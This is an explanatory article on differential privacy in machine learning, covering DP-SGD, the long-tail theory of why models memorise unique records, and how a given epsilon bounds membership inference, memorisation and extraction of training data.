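# Memorisation and leakage of unique training examples by models trained with differential privacy

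## What a privacy guarantee promises about a single training record

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of procedures that compute something from data. When the procedure is training a machine learning model, DP limits how much any one training record can change the probability of producing a particular model. It is the main formal privacy guarantee in machine learning. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed it. Models trained with DP can still leak records, either because an error in the training code or the arithmetic broke the guarantee, or because the guarantee allows more leakage than people assume.

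Suppose a hospital trains a language model on a million clinical notes, one of which contains the only mention of a patient's name. It then publishes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and probe them indefinitely. After ordinary training, the hospital can tell the patient very little, because nobody can predict which records a model will store. In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted describes this as common ground among specialists. After training with differential privacy, the hospital can tell her that training would have been nearly as likely to produce the published model without her note, and it can quantify how close the two probabilities are.

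### The definition

Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, give the definition in its usual form. Let A be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

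Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any set of outcomes, such as all models that complete "the password is" with the clerk's password. If training without the note produces such a model 1% of the time, training with the note can produce one at most about 2.7% of the time at ε = 1 and δ = 0. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much less likely the note can make an outcome, too.

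An old survey technique illustrates the inequality. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* describes a questionnaire about illegal drugs in which each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A drug user then answers yes 75% of the time and everyone else 25% of the time. No answer is more than three times as likely from one kind of person as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. The surveyor can still estimate how common drug use is, because the coin flips average out over many people.

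The privacy budget, ε, limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0 the output would not depend on the data, so the model would be useless. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics, and that deep learning practitioners relax this limit to about 10.

δ is a small additive allowance on top of the cap, and its size matters more than its place in the formula suggests. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues consider, each record has its own tell-tale output, which appears with probability δ if the record is present and never otherwise. Over n records an attacker can then expect δn certain identifications. For the hospital's million notes that means ten patients at δ = 10⁻⁵ and a hundredth of a patient at δ = 10⁻⁸, which is why the usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n. The Gaussian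 noise that private training relies on does not fail in this all-or-nothing way; with it the cap loosens gradually for unlikely outcomes.

Researchers define "neighbouring" datasets in two ways. Some compare datasets that differ by one added or removed record, while others compare datasets of equal size in which one record has been replaced. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) calls these unbounded and bounded DP, respectively. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so at the same ε the replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong. Comparing published values of ε can therefore mislead unless the reader checks which definition each paper uses.

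The other choice is what counts as one record, the unit of protection. In a table of patients, a record is a row. In text, it could be a sentence, a fixed-length sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), a document, or everything that one user wrote. If the hospital counts each note as a record and a patient has forty notes, the stated ε applies to each note separately. Her forty notes together get only the weaker protection given by group privacy. It can also be unclear whose record it is. Mireshghallah's lecture slides, *Differential Privacy*, give the example of a message to Bob about Alice's divorce, where the record might be Bob's or the sender's but the secret is Alice's.

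After training, nothing anyone does to the model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the training data again. Ponomareva and colleagues list this property, called invariance to post-processing, as one of the two most important properties of DP. The guarantee holds even if an attacker queries the hospital's model a million times, reads its weights directly or cross-references its output with a stolen address book. It also holds under harmless processing such as compression. It does not cover a second training run on the same notes, which uses more of the privacy budget.

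### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network under DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set it out in the form that practitioners still use. Ordinary training repeats one small step thousands of times. Each step takes a batch of records, works out which change to the weights would reduce the model's error on them, and makes a little of that change. DP-SGD alters the step so that no single record can contribute much to it. With N records, an intended batch size L, a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier σ and a learning rate η, one step runs as follows.

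1. Draw a batch at random. Each record enters independently with probability L/N.
2. For each record x in the batch, compute its own gradient g(x), the vector that points in the direction in which the model's error on x rises fastest.
3. Clip each gradient to length C at most, by replacing g(x) with g(x) / max(1, ‖g(x)‖/C). Short gradients pass through unchanged.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random Gaussian noise to the sum, with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, and divide the result by L.
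6. Move the weights a distance set by η in the opposite direction.

Differentially private training clips each record's gradient before summing because a gradient has no natural upper limit, and a record unlike the rest of the data can produce a very large one. Without a limit on each record's contribution, no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide it. Engineers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and in those cases they can clip the batch average instead, but this would let one record dominate the average.

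If C = 1 and σ = 4, and the note with the password has a gradient of length 50, clipping shortens that gradient to length 1. The noise along its direction has a standard deviation of 4, four times the most that the note can add. If a thousand notes in the batch have gradients in the same direction, because they all use the same phrase for a chest infection, their clipped gradients can add up to a length of 1,000, and the noise hardly changes the total. DP-SGD therefore learns what many records share far more easily than what only one record contains, without testing which content is private.

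Abadi and colleagues considered the simpler design of training normally and adding noise to the final weights. They rejected it because nobody has a useful, tight bound on how much a neural network's final weights depend on one record, and noise sized for the worst case would destroy the model. Adding noise at every step avoids this problem. The final weights are only a function of the noisy sums, so the post-processing property extends the privacy guarantee to them. Each step adds some privacy loss, however, and an accounting calculation has to total it. For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, so that each record takes part about a hundred times, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε ≈ 1.26 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Ten years later, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) states the step in essentially the same form.

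### What an observer can conclude

A factor of e^ε on the probability of an outcome is hard to picture, and Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, translate it into beliefs. They imagine an observer who knows every other record in the dataset and also knows the contents of the target record. The one thing this observer does not know is whether the target record was in the training set, and they start with a probability p that it was. Then they study the model. By Bayes' rule, their new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio between the probability of this model with the record and its probability without the record. With δ = 0, DP caps that ratio at e^ε, so the new probability can be at most

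p / (p + (1 − p) × e^−ε)

An observer who starts at 50% has odds of one to one. These can rise to 7.4 to one (88%) at ε = 2 and to 2,981 to one (99.97%) at ε = 8. The table applies the formula to three starting points.

| ε | Cap on the ratio (e^ε) | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
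| 5 | 148 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

A hospital can also do the calculation in reverse, choosing how confident it will allow an observer to become and solving for ε (*Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning*, 2021). If the observer starts at 50% confidence, ε can be at most about 0.4 to keep them below 60%, or about 2.2 to keep them below 90%.

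By this measure, a guarantee of ε = 8, which is within the range that deep learning practitioners accept, rules out almost nothing. An observer with a faint suspicion could in principle become nearly certain. But these figures are upper bounds that assume an observer with knowledge hardly anyone has and cover every procedure with the given ε. Kazan and colleagues note that some common procedures cannot reach the bound. A large ε therefore leaves the record's safety unproven, and its actual exposure has to be determined by experiment or by a finer analysis of the particular algorithm.

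When δ is positive, the ceiling on belief is slightly weaker and can fail with probability greater than δ. Kazan and colleagues show that the common description of (ε, δ)-DP as "ε-DP that holds with probability 1 − δ" is wrong. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, for example, the 88% figure still holds to the nearest percentage point, with probability at least 99%. For Gaussian noise, the true chance of failure seems to be even lower. Sørensen and colleagues simulated the Gaussian mechanism under the replace-one definition, and their own bounds on belief failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allowed.

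### Four kinds of leakage

A model might leak more about a record than whether it was in the training set. Four terms cover most of the research, and they are easy to confuse.

Counterfactual memorisation is a measurement that somebody with the training data can make. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a record x as

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

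They estimated counterfactual memorisation by training 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. A document's score was the difference between the two groups in the share of its tokens predicted correctly. One news item printed in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models that had trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right. A stock-options notice that existed in many near-identical copies scored 0.04, because a model could learn it from the other copies. The idea comes from earlier work on image classifiers. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) stress that it differs from overfitting, which is averaged over a whole dataset and cannot identify individual records. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024)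 notes its similarity to the definition of DP. Both definitions compare training with a record to training without it. However, counterfactual memorisation is an average over many training sets and uses one measure of performance, whereas DP's bound holds for every possible outcome, even on the worst pair of neighbouring datasets.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already holds a candidate record and guesses whether the training set contained it, so they gain at most one bit. In *Attaxonomy*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) call this the attack that DP most naturally protects against, and add that it is often not the one people worry about. How much membership reveals depends on the data. Membership in a general web crawl may reveal nothing of interest, while membership in the records of a cancer clinic is close to a diagnosis. A successful guess shows that the model has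 retained something about the record, but not what it has retained.

Extraction means getting a model to output the text of a training record. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, distinguish two forms in earlier research on language models. In a targeted attack, the attacker knows the start of a record and prompts the model for the rest, such as a credit card number. In an untargeted attack, the attacker samples large amounts of text from the model and looks for passages that match the training data. Extraction can succeed even when counterfactual memorisation is close to zero. For example, a model trained on thousands of copies of a software licence may recite it word for word. Extraction can also fail when the weights hold the text. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in large language models,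 observe that extraction tests underestimate what a model stores because they find only what known methods can reach.

Reconstruction is the recovery of a training record from the model by any means. Balle and colleagues rebuilt recognisable training images from the weights of small image classifiers, which never output images, using a second neural network trained for the purpose. Their attacker knew every other training image. Part of a record may be guessable without the model, so an attack's success should be compared with the chance of guessing correctly without it. Cummings and colleagues cite a result that, with δ = 0, no attack on a DP model succeeds more than e^ε times as often as the best guess without the model. At ε = 8, this allows an attacker a 30% chance of recovering a random four-digit PIN, but only about one chance in 70 million of recovering a password of eight random lower-case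 letters.

The same ε can therefore give almost no protection against membership inference and still protect very strongly against reconstruction. An attacker who can reconstruct a record accurately can also tell whether it was in the training set, but an attacker who can tell this may still be unable to reconstruct the record. In experiments by Balle and colleagues, values of ε far too large to stop a well-informed membership attack did stop their reconstruction attacks.

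### With the record and without it

The definition only compares a model trained with the record to a model trained without it. It does not guarantee that a given string will never appear in the output, or that nobody will learn anything about the patient.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) illustrates the second point with a study that links smoking to lung disease. An insurer reads it and raises the premiums of every smoker, including Alice. The study has changed the insurer's beliefs about Alice and cost her money, but it would have done so even if she had not taken part. DP permits this, and no useful analysis could avoid it, since the purpose of such a study is to learn about smokers. Kazan and colleagues can compare an observer's beliefs before and after seeing the output only because their observer already knows all the other records and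 has nothing general left to learn.

A model can also print a string that appears in a patient's record without leaking it. If a model that was never trained on the hospital's data prints 100,000 random four-digit numbers, it will almost certainly print the patient's PIN. This leaks nothing, because the outputs don't depend on her note. DP suppresses rare details, but rarity is at best a rough proxy for sensitivity. Mireshghallah's slides illustrate this with four short clinical notes, two of which mention that the hospital's only CT scanner is broken. In the illustration, a generator trained with DP-SGD produces synthetic notes that still mention the broken scanner, although it could identify the hospital. They omit a lumbar puncture that only one original note mentions, although a doctor might need to know about it.

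When a DP-trained model prints the clerk's password, the output alone does not show whether the guarantee failed. If a model trained without that note would have printed the password about as often, perhaps because it is "123456", the guarantee holds and nothing has leaked from the note. If the note made the output more likely, but by no more than ε and δ allow, the record has leaked but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee has failed only if the difference exceeds that limit. Sales claims tend to blur these cases. NIST, which has published guidelines for evaluating DP guarantees, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be impossible, but no value of ε above zero supports that claim.

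Several common safeguards make no such comparison, so they carry no guarantee by themselves. In federated learning, phones or hospitals keep their raw data and send only gradients or updated weights to a central server. Fewer people handle the data, but the updates are computed from the records, and Balle and colleagues cite attacks that recover training examples from these updates. A federated system has a DP guarantee only if it adds clipping and noise, as in DP-SGD. Removing names leaves the rest of the record, and an age, a rare diagnosis and an admission date may together identify one person. Mireshghallah cites a simulated attack on the 2010 US census that used the published statistics to re-identify 52 million records.

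An output filter blocks suspicious text before it reaches the user. Hartmann and colleagues accept that this may work against someone who can use a model only through a company's interface, but the filter does not change the model's weights. The hospital in the example published its weights, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

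## Why models memorise records that occur only once

Neural networks fit even very odd training records, such as a clerk's password that appears in clinical notes but is no help in understanding them. Image classifiers typically label 95–100% of their training examples correctly but only 50–80% of new ones. Ordinary training can reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, after researchers replace every label with a random one. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network can only have memorised them.

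Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the first theoretical explanation of why the most accurate methods memorise records that occur only once. His measure of memorisation, an early form of counterfactual memorisation, is how much training on a record raises the probability that the model predicts its label. The score is close to 0 if the model could have worked out the label from other records, and close to 1 if it could have learnt the label only from the record itself. Feldman proved that for many kinds of data, a learning algorithm that keeps these scores low cannot reach the best possible accuracy.

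### The long-tail argument

Most classes in a dataset are mixtures of smaller groups, or subpopulations. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, include many species, some in close-up and others in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones, known as the long tail, together make up a large share of the data. A training set drawn from such data will contain many examples of some subpopulations, exactly one example of others and none of the rest.

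Suppose the hospital trains a model to assign diagnosis codes to notes, and one note describes an unusual reaction to a drug. No other note resembles it, so the model cannot infer its code from the rest. If the model memorises the code, it will probably also assign the right code to future notes about the same reaction. How much this helps depends on how common the reaction is. With n training notes, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all notes will often appear exactly once, and memorising that one note lowers the error rate by about 1/n. A subpopulation a thousand times rarer can also appear once by chance, but memorising its note barely lowers the error rate, since the hospital may never see another like it.

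It is impossible to tell from a single note which of these subpopulations it came from. An algorithm that ignores all such singletons (records that are the only training example of their subpopulation) loses accuracy on the useful ones, while memorising a useless one does not reduce accuracy. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorise them all, including those with wrong labels. As long as a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it is the best choice, even though some of these labels will be wrong. In a well-represented subpopulation, the model can learn the correct label from the other records and does not need to memorise a wrong one.

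### The cost of not fitting a singleton

Feldman turned this reasoning into a lower bound on a learner's expected error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once among n records is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. It is also the chance that the next record comes from a given one of these subpopulations.

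In one of Feldman's examples, half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from subpopulations with frequency 1/n². For n = 1,000, there are 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a thousand and 500,000 with a frequency of one in a million. A training set of 1,000 records will then contain about 184 singletons from the one-in-a-thousand subpopulations and about 500 from the one-in-a-million ones. The subpopulations of the 184 make up 18.4% of all future records, and those of the 500 only 0.05%. Averaged over all 684 singletons, τ₁ is about 0.00027. If there are two labels and the model guesses on every singleton's subpopulation, it will get half of them wrong, which puts its error rate about 9 percentage points above the optimum. Nearly all of this loss comes from the 184 singletons in the more common subpopulations, but the model can avoid it only by memorising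 all 684.

Real data often looks more like a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. For 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training records, Feldman calculated that about 17% of the records are singletons and that τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that got every singleton wrong would lose about 8 percentage points of accuracy (0.17 × 0.47). If it guessed among ten equally likely labels, it would be right a tenth of the time and lose about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%. With two labels, it would lose 4 points on top of an unavoidable error of 8.5%.

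These figures depend on the shape of the tail. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, a dataset can be full of singletons and a model that ignores them will lose almost no accuracy. The figures also assume that the labels are hard to predict from other records. In realistic data, where no two records are identical, the bound further assumes that fitting one record changes the model's predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman proved this for certain linear classifiers and argued that it probably holds for neural networks.

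### Removing the memorised images

Testing the theory requires memorisation scores for real data. Computing them directly means retraining many times without each record, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so each image was left out of the training data for about 30% of the models. For each image, they then compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

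About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or higher. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the images that scored 0.3 or higher from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points. The gap is modest, but the theory does not predict a large one, since the memorised images should include many useless outliers as well as useful singletons.

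More specifically, the theory predicts that memorising a useful singleton will help a model classify test images from the same subpopulation and hardly any others. Feldman and Zhang therefore searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on just one training image. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet but only 35 in MNIST, whose digits vary little and have thousands of examples each.

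They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Almost all the benefit of memorising those training images had come from a few similar test images.

Some of the effect is an artefact of how people assembled the datasets. When a training image had an influence above 40 points on a test image, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller than that, and those pairs mostly showed similar objects from different sources. The experiment shows that memorisation helps the networks in common use. The claim that no other method could do as well without memorisation depends on the theorem and its assumptions.

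Feldman and Zhang also found that most of the memorisation happens in the inner layers of a network, which form its representation of the images, rather than in the last layer. When they kept the inner layers of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets, 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

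### Irrelevant details

Memorising a label threatens privacy less than memorising a whole record. A model could memorise the diagnosis code for the unusual drug reaction without storing the patient's name. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate model has to store the irrelevant details as well.

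In one task, each record is a string of d bits. Each subpopulation fixes the values at a few positions and leaves the rest random, and the model has to identify which subpopulation a new string comes from. An algorithm can find the fixed positions from many strings in the same subpopulation, because their values never change, but in a single string the fixed bits look exactly like the random ones. The model can therefore recognise another string from that subpopulation only if it has stored most of the first. Similarly, if a hospital has only one note about a drug reaction, nothing in the data marks the patient's name in that note as irrelevant.

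For any learning algorithm with close to the lowest achievable error, the result is

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

X is the training data, M the model and P the true distribution of the data. The left-hand side is the mutual information, the number of bits the model reveals about the training data to somebody who already knows P. The right-hand side means at least a constant fraction of nd, the size of the dataset in bits. Since the observer already knows P, all of this information concerns the particular sample and is useless for the task itself.

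A second task imitates language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string, and each training record is a noisy copy of a prefix of that string. The model has to predict the bit that follows a new prefix. Because the new prefix can end anywhere, the model may need any bit of the training record. Brown and colleagues proved that a model with close to optimal error on this task must contain almost all the information in a large subset of the records.

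Mutual information between a model and its training records does not guarantee that an attacker can extract them, so researchers also tested extraction directly. They generated 500 strings of 1,000 bits from 500 equally common subpopulations, with about 17% of the positions fixed in each, and trained simple classifiers on them. The attacker knew the label of a singleton, a string that was the only one from its subpopulation, and could query the model. One attack started from a random string and set each bit in turn to the value that made the model more confident in that label. It recovered essentially every bit from logistic regression and 94% from a small neural network. Another simple attack on the neural network recovered 97.7%, while guessing would give 50%. In one training run of the neural network, the attacker could already recover almost 90% of the bits when the network still misclassified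 nearly all new strings from the singletons' subpopulations.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which simplifies text and image data considerably, and they cover only subpopulations with exactly one training record. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to subpopulations with several records and to continuous data, which is closer to what neural networks process. The proof uses the fact that a model can learn about future records only through its training records. If two records from the same subpopulation are only faintly similar, most of what the model stores about one is irrelevant to the other, so it has to store a lot of information to retain one useful bit.

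Feldman and colleagues showed that for bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters in d dimensions, spaced so that one example is just enough to learn from, a model trained on k examples must store on the order of d/k bits of irrelevant information. If d = 10,000 and constant factors are ignored, that is 10,000 bits for one example, 1,000 for ten and 100 for a hundred. Simple algorithms come close to this minimum. For the bit strings of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster as k grows, roughly as d/4^k. Feldman and colleagues argue that their result is relevant to large language models, because predicting the next token involves recognising which cluster of similar contexts the current one belongs to, and many clusters have few examples. This is an analogy, and they do not prove a bound for language models.

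### A name on a single X-ray

A record can also be ordinary except for one detail. Hospitals sometimes print patients' names on X-ray films, and the software that removes them may miss one. Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, imitated this by adding a feature to a single training image. On small photographs it was the letter A in a corner, and on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection it was the invented name JOHN. After training, they measured how strongly the network reacted to the feature with an M score:

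M = average over images x of [P(y | x with the feature) − P(y | x without it)]

Here y is the label of the training image that contained the feature, and the average is over training images with that label. An M of 0.1 means that adding the feature raises the network's confidence in y by ten percentage points on average. Hartley and colleagues considered the feature memorised if the rise was statistically significant.

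| Dataset | Networks trained | Share that memorised the feature | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial points) | 1,000 | 65% | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| CelebA (faces) | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

The shares are high, but the effects on natural images are small. On CheXpert, 60% means six networks out of ten, and the name raised confidence by an average of 0.7 of a percentage point, a shift that a significance test over many images can detect. The M score also compares two versions of an image in the same network, rather than networks trained with and without the feature, so some of the reaction could be a chance response to an unfamiliar mark. An earlier paper, *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022),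 partly addressed this by using random patches as a comparison, and some networks still reacted more strongly to the planted letter. In both studies, the tester has to know the feature already. A high score shows that a network responds to JOHN, but not that somebody could recover the name from its weights.

Hartley and colleagues used the two-moons data to study when networks memorise a unique feature. The points form two interlocking crescents, which two coordinates are enough to tell apart. The researchers added a third coordinate, which was 0 for every point except one, where it was 1. Of 500 networks, 82.6% memorised the exception. When they added random noise to the third coordinate, so that non-zero values were no longer rare, the share fell to 41.4%. By the same logic, a name on one X-ray is at greater risk of being memorised in a collection with no other names than in one where every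 X-ray carries a different name.

Standard regularisation techniques discourage a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, weight decay keeps the weights small, and data augmentation trains on altered copies of each image. Hartley and colleagues tried each of these, as well as batch normalisation, and none reliably prevented memorisation. On Fashion-MNIST the highest M scores over ten runs ranged from 0.011 to 0.19, compared with an average of 0.4 in the main experiment, so regularisation may have weakened memorisation. Augmentation can also make it worse. Hartley and Tsaftaris, who defined their M score differently, saw the average on CIFAR-10 rise from 0.018 to 0.13, possibly because the network was now trained on the planted letter in many slightly different images. Stopping training early did not help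 either, as about 40% of networks trained on the two-moons data had memorised the feature after one pass. In experiments that planted secrets in the training text of language models, memorisation began similarly early.

Unlike DP-SGD, these techniques do not limit how much a single record can contribute to the model. Hartley and colleagues trained all of their networks without DP, so their results do not show how much DP-SGD would have suppressed the feature.

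### What a private learner gives up

If accuracy on rare subpopulations depends on memorising singletons, a guarantee that prevents memorisation must reduce accuracy on them. Feldman's theorem gives the size of the loss. Suppose the other records leave ten labels equally likely for a singleton. A model trained without the singleton predicts its label correctly 10% of the time. Under (ε, δ)-DP, a model trained with it can do so at most e^ε × 10% + δ of the time, which is about 27% at ε = 1. In the Zipf example with 50,000 records, a private learner's error must therefore be at least 5.8 percentage points above the lowest achievable at ε = 1, and at least 2.1 points above it at ε = 2.

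With 10 equally likely labels, the theorem no longer implies any loss once ε reaches about 2.3, where e^ε = 10. With 1,000 labels, the threshold is ε ≈ 6.9. The label argument is therefore weak at the values of ε near 10 that deep learning practitioners accept, unless the number of possible labels is very large.

The argument about irrelevant details holds up better. Brown and colleagues combined their result with a known limit on how much information a DP model can contain about independently drawn records:

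I(X; M | P) ≤ n × [2ε(e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1) + δd + h(δ)]

When δ is tiny, h(δ) is negligible, and at ε = 8 the limit is at most about two dozen bits per record on average, almost regardless of the records' length. Near-optimal accuracy on these tasks requires a constant fraction of d bits per record. For long enough records, a model therefore cannot stay within the limit and also reach near-optimal accuracy, even at an ε that offers hardly any protection against a well-informed membership attack.

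Limiting memorisation also reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman compared two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each, one with 50,000 training records and the other with 10,000, under a limit on memorisation equivalent to ε ≈ 1.8 with ten labels. The limit reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller group. The smaller group lost more because more of its subpopulations had only one or a few records. Experiments with DP-SGD have found the same pattern. In the settings that Feldman and colleagues analysed, the only way to reduce memorisation without losing accuracy is to collect more examples from the same clusters, so that the model can rely on what those examples have in common.

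## How much memorisation and extraction a given ε permits

Each value of ε sets an upper limit on both the counterfactual memorisation score and the chance of extracting a secret. Both limits depend on how well anyone could tell a model trained with a record from one trained without it. At ε = 8 the limit on memorisation is almost useless, but the limit on extraction can still be strict if the secret is hard to guess.

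### The trade-off function

In a membership inference attack, the attacker can raise a false alarm, by answering "present" when the record was absent, or miss the record, by answering "absent" when it was present. Always answering "present" avoids every miss but raises every possible false alarm. The trade-off function f(α) is the lowest miss rate that any test can reach with a false alarm rate of at most α. If the model reveals nothing about the record, f(α) = 1 − α, and the curve drops as leakage grows. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, give the curve that (ε, δ)-DP guarantees:

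f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α, e^−ε × (1 − δ − α)}

The curve limits much more than membership guesses. Let q be the probability that a model trained without the record does some particular thing, such as completing a prompt with a door code. Training with the record can raise that probability to at most 1 − f(q), which for δ = 0 is

1 − f(q) = min{e^ε × q, 1 − e^−ε × (1 − q)}

The term e^ε × q comes directly from the definition of DP. The other comes from applying the definition to the opposite event, in which the model fails to produce the code. If this event has probability 1 − q for a model trained without the record, it must have probability at least e^−ε × (1 − q) for a model trained with it.

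### The cap on memorisation

If a model's score on a record always lies between 0 and 1, as the share of correctly predicted tokens does, counterfactual memorisation cannot exceed the largest gap between q and 1 − f(q). Under pure DP, where δ = 0, the gap is widest at q = 1/(e^ε + 1), and the record can raise that probability to e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Hence

memorisation ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

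The cap is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.76 at ε = 2 and 0.999 at ε = 8. The news item in capital letters scored 0.65 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A guarantee of ε = 1.5 would have ruled out a score that high, but ε = 2 would have allowed it.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that some ε-DP procedure reaches the cap exactly. For example, the drug survey with coin flips has e^ε = 3, so the cap is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, which equals the gap between the survey's two rates of yes answers.

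For (ε, δ)-DP the cap becomes δ + (1 − δ) × tanh(ε/2), which is close to tanh(ε/2) when δ is tiny. For Gaussian noise the cap is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and μ is the most that one record can shift the result, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A single noisy release with μ = 1 satisfies DP with ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The general formula gives a cap of 0.975 for these values of ε and δ, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 0.38. The general cap is higher because it must also hold for procedures that have the same ε and δ but leak far more than Gaussian noise does.

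These caps apply only to scores with an upper limit. Log-loss, the error measure that language models usually train on, grows without bound as the probability the model gives the right token approaches zero. A small change in how often that probability is near zero can therefore change the average loss by any amount. Cutting the score off at a maximum M restores a cap of M × tanh(ε/2).

In practice, memorisation under DP can be far below the cap. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, at values of ε from 0.05 to 16, on data containing planted texts that occurred up to eight times. Every DP model's memorisation score was within 0.006 of zero. In most runs the cap was too high for any violation to be possible or visible. In the strictest run, with ε = 0.05 and one copy, the cap was 0.025 and the measured score was −0.006. The experiment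 is weak evidence of how well DP protects records that occur once, because a single copy scored only 0.007 even without DP. Eight copies scored 0.55 without DP, so the noise did suppress memorisation of repeated text.

A memorisation score also does not determine how easily an attacker can recover the text, so extraction needs a separate cap. Che and colleagues describe a model that narrows each of the next four tokens from 16 possibilities to four equally likely ones, always including the right one. The average probability of the right token rises from 1/16 to 1/4, which gives a memorisation score of 0.19. But 256 continuations remain equally likely, so a single guess at the whole text has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

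### The cap on extraction

Suppose one clinical note contains a random six-digit door code, and an attacker with access to the model may make one guess. If the hospital had trained without the note, the model would contain no information about the code, and any guess would be right with probability κ = 1/1,000,000. This is the baseline. Adding the note can multiply the probability that the attack outputs a given code by at most e^ε. That holds for each of the million possible codes, so it also holds on average over them:

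success ≤ e^ε × κ

The attacker succeeds at most 7 times in a million at ε = 2 and 3,000 times in a million at ε = 8. For any trade-off function f, the probability of success is at most 1 − f(κ).

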